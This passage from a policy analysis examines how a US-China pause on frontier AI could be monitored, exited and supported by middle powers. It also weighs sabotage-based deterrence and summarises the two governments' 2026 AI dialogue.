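A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But each country gains only 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on inspectors. Gan sets the cost of inspectors at 27*m*, where *m* is the number of discoveries a month, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 discoveries a month. Monitoring can be both sufficient and worth its cost only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

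The window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Their models stay the same, but a secret project that starts later has more computing power and overtakes the paused leader sooner.

| Months since the pause began | Months available to respond | Discoveries a month needed | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
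| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

In this example the agreement can last until month 18.9. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. An agreement that also made both countries do the same amount of safety research could last until month 25.5, because the pause would then be worth more to them.

A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as at the start of the main example. If China built up its chip industry, an agreement would therefore be harder to keep, even if Chinese models were no closer to American ones.

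Gan says that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are only examples. In the game, monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter a country that weighs its gains and losses as Gan assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments that feared a catastrophe would want better odds. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is itself a decisive success, but in his own simulation a leader that waited 36 months before restarting would still reach the most advanced level first.

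The window shrinks only because computing power grows. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If it did not grow, the window would stay open at 12 months, apart from the effects of better algorithms. A coalition that includes the chip suppliers could therefore extend an agreement between the United States and China by restricting chip supplies to both countries, as well as by keeping chips from holdouts.

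### How states would leave

Scher and colleagues think it could take decades for researchers to show that superintelligence would be safe, and they want their halt to last until then. Governments are more likely to join if they know how the agreement would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explained what would happen if one country wanted to leave.

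A fixed end date for the agreement would be simple and easy to check, but AI companies could spend the last year stockpiling chips and lobbying against renewal. A panel of experts could judge when AI was safe, but governments might disagree with the panel or with one another about which risks mattered. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement runs for a fixed period and sets up a new organisation at the start. At the end of the period, that organisation would specify what had to happen before governments could raise the limits. Its members would still have to resist pressure from companies that stood to earn billions from lenient conditions.

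He would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. Four months is short for a treaty, and it could be too short if the withdrawing country had already prepared in secret. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

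Holdouts also make an agreement less credible to its members. Finke thinks one of the most likely legal grounds for leaving would be that a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking its members. If the United States and China expected this within two years, each would prepare to restart, and the other would notice. A wider coalition would make both more likely to stay.

### What middle powers could do without the great powers

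Some writers think other countries need not wait for the United States and China to act. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal by Alex Amadori and colleagues, describes a coalition that would renounce superintelligence, restrict trade with countries that continued to develop it, and grow until even the superpowers preferred to join.

If every country except the United States and China halted AI research, more than 80 per cent of the world's AI compute would remain outside the coalition. The coalition's power would come from what it could withhold from those two countries. Its chip suppliers could deprive both of most new chips, but they are unlikely to try because they depend so heavily on the United States. A European threat to close its market would be safer, but it might not persuade the US government to halt work on a technology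 it considers essential to its security.

Middle powers would be more useful in preparing an agreement that the United States and China might later want. They could register the chips in their own data centres, train inspectors and test verification methods on one another. A system that already worked between, say, Britain, Japan and Canada would save months of negotiation after a serious accident, and neither the United States nor China would have the advantage of having designed it.

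### Sabotage in place of an agreement

A state could also try to stop a rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would let another gain a decisive lead in AI. A threatened power would spy on its rival's project, then interfere with training through cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would seriously try to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the leading powers.

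The proposal is attractive because it does not require a holdout's consent. It could also support a treaty. Under the Scher draft, states would gather their chips in declared sites, where other members could more easily disable them if a government broke the agreement.

Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone in time. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is obvious when it happens, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such projects are hard to observe. A government could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake an ordinary data centre for an attempt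 at superintelligence and attack it without cause.

Sabotage might not achieve much either. A cyberattack could ruin a training run, but the developer could probably restart from a saved earlier version of the model. Bombing would cause longer delays, but bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. The threat is therefore most believable against countries that cannot retaliate. The United States and China could together use it against a small holdout, at the risk of starting a war on uncertain intelligence, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement between the two.

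### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about a halt. Their teams discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks, and the governments set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

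On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, negotiators had still not settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

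The Shenzhen meeting produced one new understanding. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a major military action. The understanding covers how AI is used, so it would not limit the training of new models.

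In a speech in Shenzhen that week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But he later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that the United States was ahead in the race and had to stay ahead.

Small agreements have sometimes come before larger ones. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But by then the three countries had been negotiating a test ban for five years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders. The present dialogue has an emergency channel, but no comparable negotiations have preceded it. Trump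 and Xi's next opportunity to advance the dialogue is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.
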